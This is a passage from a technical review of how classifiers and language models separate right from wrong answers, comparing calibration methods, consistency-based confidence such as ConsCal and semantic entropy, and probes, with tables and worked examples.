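Label smoothing did the most harm, more than doubling AURC (lower is better) on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues trace this to the correct predictions. Label smoothing and mixup both improved overall calibration but made the network underconfident on the pictures it got right, so the scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped more. With a target of 0.9, the network is penalized for confidence above that, even on a very easy picture. Easy and moderately easy pictures then get similar scores, which no longer distinguish them. The later paper argues that, in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' decomposition, label smoothing reduces calibration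 loss but increases grouping loss.

Temperature scaling does not destroy information in this way, because users can go back to the original raw scores. To undo label smoothing, they have to retrain the network.

These results don't fully support the general claim that calibration methods are "useless or harmful" for failure prediction. On CIFAR-10, focal loss hardly changed AUROC in the first paper and gave a slightly higher AUROC than standard training in the follow-up, at 0.907 against 0.901. On CIFAR-100 in the follow-up, focal loss cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.057, while AUROC moved only from 0.849 to 0.846. Mixup gave a lower AURC than standard training for three of the four networks tested on CIFAR-100. In two of those cases this was only because mixup made the network more accurate, but that accuracy still benefits someone who uses the network to filter predictions. The case against label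 smoothing is much stronger, and Zhu and colleagues report similar harm from training-time methods on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can have both a low ECE and a good ranking, and they cite flat minima as evidence. Training moves the weights toward a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. At a flat minimum, a correct prediction stays correct under such changes, which suggests that the right class leads by a wide margin. They therefore expected correct and wrong predictions to be further apart in confidence at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

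The method combines two existing techniques. Stochastic weight averaging averages the network's weights from many points in training, and sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep its loss low even under the worst small change to its weights. For the 110-layer network, the combination raised AUROC, as the table shows, and cut ECE from 0.041 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.157 to 0.034 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.847.

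Their explanation is plausible, but its effect is hard to isolate because the networks also became more accurate, and AUROC tends to rise with accuracy. Late in standard training, however, AUROC fell while test accuracy kept rising, which suggests that the confidence scores themselves got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With flat minima, AUROC rose until the end of training. Whatever the mechanism, the results show that calibration and discrimination can improve together.

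### Recalibration that uses more than the score

A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information beyond the score, such as the predicted class. Suppose a classifier makes 200 predictions, all with confidence 0.8. It predicts "dog" 100 times and is right 90 times, and predicts "wolf" 100 times and is right 70 times. ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. Changing the confidence to 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for wolves leaves ECE at 0 but raises AUROC to 0.66.

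In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) disagree with Zhu and colleagues and argue that proper calibration can help to detect errors. They point out that a single temperature treats overconfident and underconfident classes alike. In one network tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 11.5% of the classes were underconfident before temperature scaling and 58% were afterwards. They instead measure each class's average confidence minus its accuracy, then raise the temperature for overconfident classes and lower it for underconfident ones.

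For another network on the same pictures, ECE was 0.038 without correction, 0.014 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.011 with separate temperatures. Ao and colleagues then removed the least certain predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest. Both forms of temperature scaling did better than no correction, and separate temperatures did best, especially when they removed 15% to 40% of predictions. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy before any removals but fell behind once they removed just 5%.

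This is some evidence that recalibration can improve a ranking, but it is weaker than Zhu and colleagues' evidence in the other direction because it consists of curves, without AUROC values or repeated training runs. Ao and colleagues also rank predictions by entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes, instead of by the top probability. Temperature can affect the two rankings differently, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable. Using separate temperatures can also change the predicted answer, though the Tiny-ImageNet network's accuracy barely changed, from 64.8% before the correction to 64.9% after it.

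### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. It sorts labelled predictions by confidence and starts with each one as its own group, with an accuracy of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever a group has a lower accuracy than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and assigns the merged group their combined accuracy.

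Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, but it can create ties. Suppose five predictions have confidence 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first and third are wrong. With 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both scores with the average of their outcomes, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. AUROC on these five predictions rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because the misordered pair is now tied. On new data, the same ties may erase informative differences.

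Isotonic regression fits a curve that can only rise, so it can't fix scores that tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Cacioli reported such scores for DeepSeek-R1, with an AUROC of 0.031. Isotonic regression would merge almost all of them into one value near the model's accuracy, which would give an excellent ECE but an AUROC of about 0.5. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.97, so the standard correction would discard nearly all the information in them.

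With many classes, the method can also make calibration worse. Ao and colleagues applied it to five ImageNet networks, and ECE rose from between 0.030 and 0.062 to between 0.268 and 0.284. The likely cause is that the usual multi-class version fits a separate curve for each class, and with 1,000 classes there are few examples for each curve. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number and so is much harder to overfit, lowered ECE in every case.

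### Recalibrated language models

In language models, calibration can also get much worse while the ranking of predictions stays largely intact. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. The models gave one probability for the whole case and a score for each paragraph of facts. Saka then combined the paragraph scores with formulas for updating beliefs on independent evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, ECE rose from 0.158 for the model's own probability to 0.457 for the combined score, while AUROC fell only from 0.830 to 0.816. For GPT-5.5, ECE rose from 0.205 to 0.463 and AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.783.

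The formulas used a violation rate of nearly 90%, as in the training data, but only half the cases in Saka's sample ended in a violation, so the combined scores were much too high. Correcting them with a single fitted parameter removed almost all of the calibration error. That correction would fail on ordinary cases, where violations are far more common than in the sample, just as a temperature fitted at one accuracy failed at another in Si and colleagues' experiment.

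The study is a single-author preprint from a legal-technology company, and its 200 cases leave wide margins of error. Its AUROC is type 1, so it measures how well the scores separate violations from non-violations, and only indirectly how well they separate correct predictions from wrong ones. If the scores are all too high, many predictions can become "violation" without changing this AUROC.

Another approach replaces the model's stated confidence with a new score. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while the model's weights stay fixed, to estimate whether a forecast would prove correct. The probes had a much lower ECE than the stated confidence in all three models tested: an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Unlike temperature scaling, a probe can give different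 scores to two answers with the same stated confidence, so it could also improve discrimination, though the lower ECE alone doesn't establish that it does.

A third option is to train the model itself. Sarfati and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can worsen calibration, because a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious guess. Damani and colleagues add a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward. An overconfident model can raise this reward by lowering its confidence across the board, as temperature scaling would, but it can raise it more by also learning which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

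## Consistency as a source of confidence

Recalibration adjusts a score the model has already produced, so it adds little new evidence about whether the answer is right. Consistency methods collect more evidence by getting several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. The answers may come from different stages of training, repeated runs of one model or different versions of the question.

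By the end of training, a large network is confident about almost everything, and its final scores don't show which answers it reached early and which it kept changing. Copies of the network saved earlier in training preserve that information, so two answers with the same final score can differ in how much those copies agree on them.

When a language model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning. Once a calculation has ended in 42, the model will almost certainly answer 42, even if the calculation contains a mistake. A second run starts again from the question and may reason differently. If that run ends in 54, at least one of the two answers is wrong, which the high probability of 42 in the first run did not indicate.

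### How ConsCal works

Si and colleagues based consistency calibration (ConsCal) on work by Swayamdipta and colleagues, who in 2020 used changes in a model's predictions during training to measure how hard each example was. ConsCal uses the same changes to set confidence:

1. Save N copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different points in training. The main experiments use five.
2. Run every checkpoint on the question, and give the last checkpoint's answer as the system's answer.
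3. Count how many checkpoints give that answer.
4. Assign confidence 1 if the count is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is whichever works best on development questions.

ConsCal doesn't take a majority vote, because the earlier checkpoints are less accurate than the last one. It therefore leaves base accuracy unchanged, as temperature scaling does.

In the *Pulp Fiction* example, the system answered Neil Diamond instead of Urge Overkill, and temperature scaling lowered its confidence only from 0.93 to 0.58. The retrieved passage mentions both. The network answered Urge Overkill after the first and third passes through the training data but had changed to Neil Diamond by the fifth and last pass. ConsCal set the confidence to 0 because the earlier checkpoints disagreed, but it did not recover the right answer.

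### ConsCal's results

Si and colleagues published these results in 2022 for a reader built on BERT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. ConsCal had a MacroCE of 0.317 on Natural Questions and 0.390 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.425 and 0.456 for temperature scaling. The table also lists the other variants, all with five checkpoints or five networks. The "all passages" version of the system compares candidates across ten passages, and the "one passage" version picks a passage first.

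| MacroCE (lower is better) | Natural Questions, all passages | Natural Questions, one passage | HotpotQA, all passages | HotpotQA, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.445 | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.477 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.425 | 0.446 | 0.456 | 0.479 |
| Final scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.415 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.447 |
| ConsCal, share of checkpoints | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.407 | 0.422 |
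| ConsCal, 0 or 1 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Five separate networks, 0 or 1 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.413 |

The third row matters because MacroCE rewards extreme scores, so some of ConsCal's advantage could come from using only 0 and 1. Si and colleagues dismiss that explanation because ConsCal easily beats the baseline in that row. But a misprint in their main table (0.532 for 0.415) makes ConsCal's lead on Natural Questions look like 0.215 instead of 0.098. The lead is only 0.052 in the one-passage version, and on HotpotQA it is 0.054 and 0.029.

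How much of the gain comes from using 0s and 1s depends on the order of the changes. On Natural Questions with all passages, ConsCal improves on the uncorrected scores by 0.127. Rounding the final scores, without using any checkpoints, gives 0.030 of that improvement. When the starting point is the share of checkpoints that agree, rounding adds 0.038. Rounding therefore accounts for between a fifth and a third of the gain. In the one-passage version, however, rounding the final scores alone gives about three fifths of the gain. Consistency still helps in every comparison, but by less than the main table suggests.

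AUROC for the rounded methods can be worked out from the published numbers. Let t be the share of correct answers that get confidence 1, and f the share of wrong answers that do. A correct answer outranks a wrong one with probability t(1 − f), and the two tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), so

$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f) = 1 - \text{MacroCE}.$$

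ConsCal's AUROC was therefore 0.68 on Natural Questions and 0.61 on HotpotQA with all passages. The rounded final scores had AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.556. This comparison doesn't show whether ConsCal ranks answers better than temperature scaling, because unrounded scores have fewer ties and probably a higher AUROC than their rounded versions.

These figures also show that ConsCal's scores are far from real probabilities. On Natural Questions, it gave about half of the answers a confidence of 1, and only about 52% of those were right. About 18% of the answers with confidence 0 were right. Someone who knows these rates can still use the scores, but someone who took 1 to mean certainty would accept many wrong answers. ConsCal's ECE was 0.331, worse than with no correction.

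Si and colleagues tested whether the training history matters or whether any group of networks would work. They trained five networks from different random starting points, took the majority answer and set confidence by the level of agreement. This did almost as well as ConsCal on Natural Questions (last row of the table), and its answers were more accurate (37.8% against 35.2%). They conclude that training history remains important, but the evidence is weak. ConsCal's lead on Natural Questions is 0.005 with all passages, and the separate networks did slightly better on HotpotQA with one passage. Disagreement between networks seems to be the main source of information, and checkpoints provide it with little extra compute.

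The number of checkpoints made little difference. MacroCE on Natural Questions was 0.317 with 5 checkpoints, 0.318 with 9 and 0.306 with 17. A linear classifier that learned a weight for each checkpoint also scored 0.317 with 5.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Few people have access to a model's checkpoints, but anyone who can use a language model can ask it the same question several times. Random choices during text generation make the answers vary. In the study by Del and colleagues, the system gives the most common of K answers, and its sample consistency is the share of the K answers that match it:

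$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

Here a_i is the i-th answer and â is the most common one, with ties broken at random.

Small samples often fail to show a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model always gives one of two answers to each question, and gives its usual answer 95% of the time on question A but only 60% of the time on question B. Two samples agree 90.5% of the time on A and 52% of the time on B, so about half the time they show no sign of uncertainty about B. Eight samples all agree 66% of the time on A and less than 2% of the time on B.

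Del and colleagues measured this effect with three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice, and drew ten answers to each question. They then repeatedly picked a fixed number of the ten at random and computed AUROC. Using eight samples instead of two raised the AUROC of sample consistency from 0.67 to 0.76 in science and engineering and from 0.63 to 0.71 in the humanities. The gain in mathematics was about as large.

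Part of this change may occur because drawing more samples changes the majority answer to some questions. The AUROC for eight samples is therefore computed on a somewhat different set of right and wrong answers from the AUROC for two.

Longer reasoning seems to make agreement between sampled answers less informative. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort and compared the results at an equal number of tokens. Sample consistency was a much weaker confidence signal at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. One possible reason is that, during a long chain of reasoning, the model already generates and discards alternatives that would otherwise show up as different answers. High effort also allows fewer samples for the same number of tokens.

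How answers are compared matters too. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) studies models that take several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound. It compares plain agreement with a version that also uses the distance between answers in an embedding space, where answers with similar meanings are close together. With two to ten samples, the embedding version had a higher AUROC, but the two versions' ECE never differed by more than 0.012, so ECE alone would not have shown the improvement.

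### Adding stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence with each answer. Del and colleagues average the stated confidences of the answers that match the majority, then average the result with the sample consistency. If two answers agree, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, their consistency is 1 and their average stated confidence is 0.85, so the combined score is 0.925. If the two answers disagree and the system picks the one with 0.9, consistency is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.70.

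Stated confidence breaks many of the ties that agreement between two samples leaves. The table shows the average AUROC over the three models.

| Confidence score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sample consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
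| Sample consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, two samples with both kinds of evidence beat eight samples with either kind alone. They did so on 14 of the 17 question sets. The exceptions were law, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). The AIME figures are very uncertain because the set has only 60 problems.

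Del and colleagues also tried unequal weights and found nearly the same AUROC as long as both parts had some influence. Combining the two rankings helped most where they had the least in common, which was in mathematics and with few samples. As the number of samples grew, the rankings became more alike and combining them helped less.

They also tried having the model read its own reasoning in a separate pass and judge how confident it should be. The best version of this reached an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, well below the 0.842 that the combined score reached with two samples. If the model can be run only one more time, having it generate a second answer appears more useful than having it review the first.

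### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count when answers are letters or numbers, but free-text answers can use different words and mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

Two answers go in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" imply each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", so they belong together. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

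The probability of a cluster c is the total probability of the answers s in it. For a question x, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. Nobody can list every possible answer, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate it from sampled answers. They group the answers that share a meaning and rescale the groups' probabilities so that they add up to 1.

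Suppose a language model answers the *Pulp Fiction* question five times:

| Answer | Cluster | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Urge Overkill | 1 | 0.30 |
| The band Urge Overkill sang it | 1 | 0.10 |
| Urge Overkill performed the song | 1 | 0.05 |
| Neil Diamond | 2 | 0.20 |
| Neil Diamond sang it | 2 | 0.05 |

The clusters have total probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. Dividing both by their sum, 0.70, gives 0.643 and 0.357, so with natural logarithms

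$$\text{SE} = -(0.643 \ln 0.643 + 0.357 \ln 0.357) \approx 0.65.$$

If the probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each cluster can replace them. The shares here are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an entropy of 0.67. Treating the five strings as five different answers would give ln 5, or 1.61, even if all five had named Urge Overkill.

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers to a question, while sample consistency applies to one answer. In this example, "Urge Overkill" has a consistency of 0.6 and "Neil Diamond" has 0.4, but semantic entropy is the same whichever answer the system gives. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are divided among meanings. If six of ten answers agree, their consistency is 0.6 whether the other four share one meaning or have four different ones, but the count-based entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

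Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For each question, they computed the entropy from ten sampled answers and graded a separate answer generated with little randomness. Over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering. Two methods that learn from labelled examples scored about the same as entropy without clustering. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations had 0.687, and a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is true had 0.698. The prompt seemed to work better with larger models, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller for newer models.

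The counts alone work nearly as well as the token probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for both versions with Falcon-7B-Instruct on the same five sets of questions. They never differ by more than 0.013, and on a set of arithmetic word problems the count-based version is slightly better, at 0.711 against 0.698. Semantic entropy can therefore be used with commercial models that return only text.

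For long passages, Farquhar and colleagues apply the method to one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy over these questions separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

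The clustering can be wrong. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The procedure put these answers in separate clusters because the year doesn't imply the day, which made a correct answer look uncertain. A looser comparison would avoid this mistake but might merge answers that differ in ways that matter, such as two drug doses.

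Semantic entropy also can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar acknowledges in a University of Oxford news release (2024). Results vary a great deal between benchmarks, and semantic entropy doesn't always reach an AUROC near 0.8. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, and the best measure based on comparing pairs of answers had 0.579. A classifier that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825, but that was its best run and not its average, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

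### Rephrased and perturbed inputs

Repeated sampling keeps the question fixed, so it measures only the variation that comes from random sampling. A model may have been trained on one wording of a question so often that it gives the same answer every time, yet answer differently when the question is reworded. Comparing answers across several wordings can reveal this instability. However, a new wording may change the question's meaning or make it harder, and disagreement then reflects that change rather than uncertainty about the original question.

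Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending semantic entropy by rephrasing the question, which they liken to cross-examination, but they don't test this. *BEACON* includes stability under paraphrase among its features, but its overall result doesn't show how much that feature contributes.

A stronger kind of perturbation tells the model what to assume. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* has a model explain a claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. Another model estimates how strongly each pair of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model has reliably learned the answer, its explanations will name Canberra under both assumptions and so agree. If its answer depends on the assumption,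 some explanations will name Sydney and others Canberra, which lowers consistency.

The method then takes the harmonic mean of this consistency and the model's certainty about its verdict, usually measured as the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". A low value for either one pulls the harmonic mean down more than it would an ordinary average. If certainty is 0.9 and consistency is 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

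On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the combined score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.235 for stated confidence. On HoVER, whose claims require several facts to verify, ECE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.394 to 0.208. Lower ECE means better calibration, but it doesn't establish that the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones any better.

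The formula also wrongly gives vague explanations a high consistency score, because they don't contradict each other. A model that says only that Sydney is prominent and Canberra is official would score high, even though the paper uses a very similar example to illustrate weak consistency. Certainty about the verdict has to make up for this, which may be why combining certainty and consistency works better than using either alone.

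### Agreement between reasoning steps

Another possibility is to look for disagreement within a single answer. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's reasoning into separate claims and uses a second model to judge whether each claim has support in the source text, fits the earlier steps and helps to establish the conclusion.

ChainUQ produces its confidence score in two stages. First, a small network uses the answering model's activations to estimate whether the final answer is correct. A correction stage then adjusts this estimate using features of the reasoning, including the share of steps that the judge accepted. In the main experiments, the answering model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge is a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

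Yu and colleagues report that their method has a higher AUROC than nine others on all four of their question sets, but its lead over the best of them is between 0.001 and 0.025. The method uses the step judgments only at the correction stage, so the comparison of correction methods is better evidence about their effect. The next table compares isotonic regression, which uses only the first-stage score, with the correction that also uses the reasoning.

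| Questions | Who grades the answers | ECE, isotonic | ECE, with reasoning | Brier score, isotonic | Brier score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | The judge | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | The judge | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | The judge | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | Exact match | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The answers are the same under both corrections, so Murphy's uncertainty term is also the same. ECE was already low with isotonic regression, which left little miscalibration to remove. Most of the fall in the Brier score on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and bAbI must therefore come from better separation of right and wrong answers.

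The large gains on three of the sets may overstate the support for step consistency, because there the model that judged the steps also decided whether the final answer was correct (second column). If it misreads a question, it may make the same mistake in both judgments, and the steps will then seem to predict correctness better than they do. The gain almost disappears on StrategyQA, where a fixed rule grades the yes-or-no answers. This could also be because StrategyQA has only 160 questions for fitting the correction, or because bad reasoning can easily end in the right yes or no. Yu and colleagues checked the judge against two larger models and found agreement of at least 91%, but larger models could share its errors. They also don't test the correction without the step judgments, so the correction's other features may account for some of the gain.

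### Costs

The methods differ both in how much computation they require and in what they require access to.

| Method | Access | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| ConsCal | Checkpoints from training | Five runs of the network |
| Separate networks | Five trained networks | Five runs, after five times the training |
| Sample consistency | Text only | K complete answers |
| Consistency and stated confidence | Text only | Two answers for most of the benefit |
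| Semantic entropy, from counts | Text only | Ten answers and up to 90 checks of whether one implies another |
| Opposing assumptions | Token probabilities | 2K explanations and 2K² checks for contradiction |
| ChainUQ | Internal activations | One answer, plus a judge that reads all of its steps |

Comparing ten answers takes 90 checks if they all have different meanings, because each of the 45 pairs is checked in both directions, but only 18 if they all mean the same. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* avoids these checks by using embeddings to cluster the answers. For ChainUQ, Yu and colleagues report about 7 milliseconds for the first stage and 5 for the correction, but these times appear to exclude the judge, which is three times the size of the model it checks.

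Repeated answers from reasoning models use especially many tokens. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per answer, so two answers could take 120,000 tokens and eight could take 480,000. Going from two answers to eight raised the AUROC of the combined score by about 0.04 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other subjects.

One way to reduce sampling is to draw extra answers only where they are likely to matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) fixes the total number of answers, draws two for every question, and uses the rest on questions where the first two disagree. With 16 answers for four questions, for example, it draws eight in the first round and keeps eight for the disputed questions. Older methods decide separately for each question when to stop, so the total number of answers isn't known in advance. All of these methods aim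 to raise accuracy, and using them for confidence takes some care because they draw different numbers of answers for different questions. A question with two matching answers out of two has a consistency of 1, and one with seven out of eight has 0.875, though the second result may be better evidence of a stable answer.

Classifiers can also predict disagreement without sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains small classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations. Training them requires repeated answers, but *ShED-HD* (2025) explains that they then need only one generation to predict whether entropy is high or low. This saves a lot of computation but requires access to the activations. A trained classifier may also do worse on unfamiliar questions, as Farquhar and colleagues found with the one they trained to predict correctness.

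Training a model to state its own consistency would remove even the need to read its activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this in a preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Before training, the model gave the highest possible confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A classifier that read its activations reached 0.805, so the model contained information that its stated confidence left out.

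The planned training failed to elicit confidence scores that distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. When the model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, it was right every time on 48% of them and wrong every time on 36%, so few questions had mixed results. Nearly all of the confidence values it learned from were high, and it could match them best by stating 95% for every question.

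## How well current models separate their own right and wrong answers

Gemma had information about its errors that didn't appear in its output, but Yona and colleagues conjecture that language models may lack the information to tell all of their true answers from their false ones. If so, a developer can't remove the errors without also discarding correct answers. The argument covers short factual questions that have a clear answer and that a model has to answer without a search engine, especially questions about obscure people and things. They argue that most progress on these questions has come from models learning more facts, and little from models getting better at distinguishing the facts they have learned from those they haven't.

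### The cost of removing errors

The argument rests partly on a simulation and partly on AUROCs measured in earlier studies, most of them between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on facts in biographies. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers a model with such an AUROC would have to withhold to avoid wrong ones. They generated 25,000 artificial confidence scores, a quarter of them for wrong answers, and drew the scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly with isotonic regression, so that any loss would come from the overlap rather than from poor calibration. The AUROC was 0.71. The first row below shows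 how many right answers were withheld when they raised the threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. The other rows give their figures for higher AUROCs.

| AUROC | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

These figures are for artificial scores, though the overlap is based on published results for real models. The first figure doesn't depend much on the exact distributions, because two normal distributions of equal variance with the same AUROC also give a loss of 52%.

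The 5% target is easier to meet than it sounds because it is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. When the model meets the target, it answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. With the simulation's two distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers.

The shape of the score distributions matters a great deal for this stricter target. If 42% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones had the top score, and all the other answers tied, AUROC would still be 0.71. But a threshold at the top score would remove every error and discard only 58% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of correct answers against errors, since AUROC alone doesn't show how many correct answers are discarded at a particular error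 rate.

Their evidence from real models is a plot of results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most frontier models in the plot seldom refuse to answer and make many errors. The models that make fewer errors refuse more often and give fewer correct answers, and no model combines few errors with many correct answers. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it directly, because each model appears at a single point, which depends on how willing its developer has made it to refuse. A model that seldom refuses might still assign higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

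The AUROCs in the review also come largely from older models, so the range of 0.70 to 0.85 may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

### Information the model doesn't express

A low AUROC for stated confidence could mean that the model lacks information about its errors or that its stated confidence doesn't reflect the information it has. Yona and colleagues acknowledge an objection based on the second possibility, that models may represent truth internally and researchers may only need better probes to read it. They doubt that a single representation covers every obscure fact, and they note that existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions.

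Sarfati and colleagues' probes give each side some support. The table compares them with stated confidence on forecasting questions.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the specialised forecaster, the probe improved only the scale of the confidence scores, not how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. For GLM-4.5-Air it improved both, and the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 even after excluding cases where the reasoning had revealed the answer or a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, excluding those cases reduced the probe's lead to 0.055, with a margin of error that includes zero.

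All three probes score below 0.80, within the range that Yona and colleagues describe, although forecasting is a different task from recalling facts. In competition mathematics, a probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the model's token probabilities. Models can therefore contain much unexpressed information about their errors, but the amount seems to depend on the task.

### Errors that a model repeats

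Methods based on agreement, including semantic entropy, can detect an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and gives the same answer every time on 70 of them, 60 that it gets right and 10 that it gets wrong. If someone accepts only those 70 answers, one in seven will still be wrong, and drawing more samples won't help.

Reasoning doesn't necessarily change a model's first answer. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer immediately, by giving it an empty reasoning block, and compared these answers with those it gave after normal reasoning. On their main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions. The stated confidence was also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. When the immediate answer was wrong,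 the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Several chains of reasoning that reach the same answer may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear, because the model may already have been likely to give that answer before any of them began. But the forecaster's prompts contain news articles, and every run sees the same ones, so answers recalled from memory could behave differently.

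Yona and colleagues also cite research in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule violations but not to factual errors. They take this as a sign that the models couldn't recognise the errors. That is possible, but failed training is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since training also failed with Gemma, which did have information about its errors.

### Extra confidence in a model's own answers

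In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model gives an answer higher confidence when the answer seems to be its own. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, put an answer in either the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

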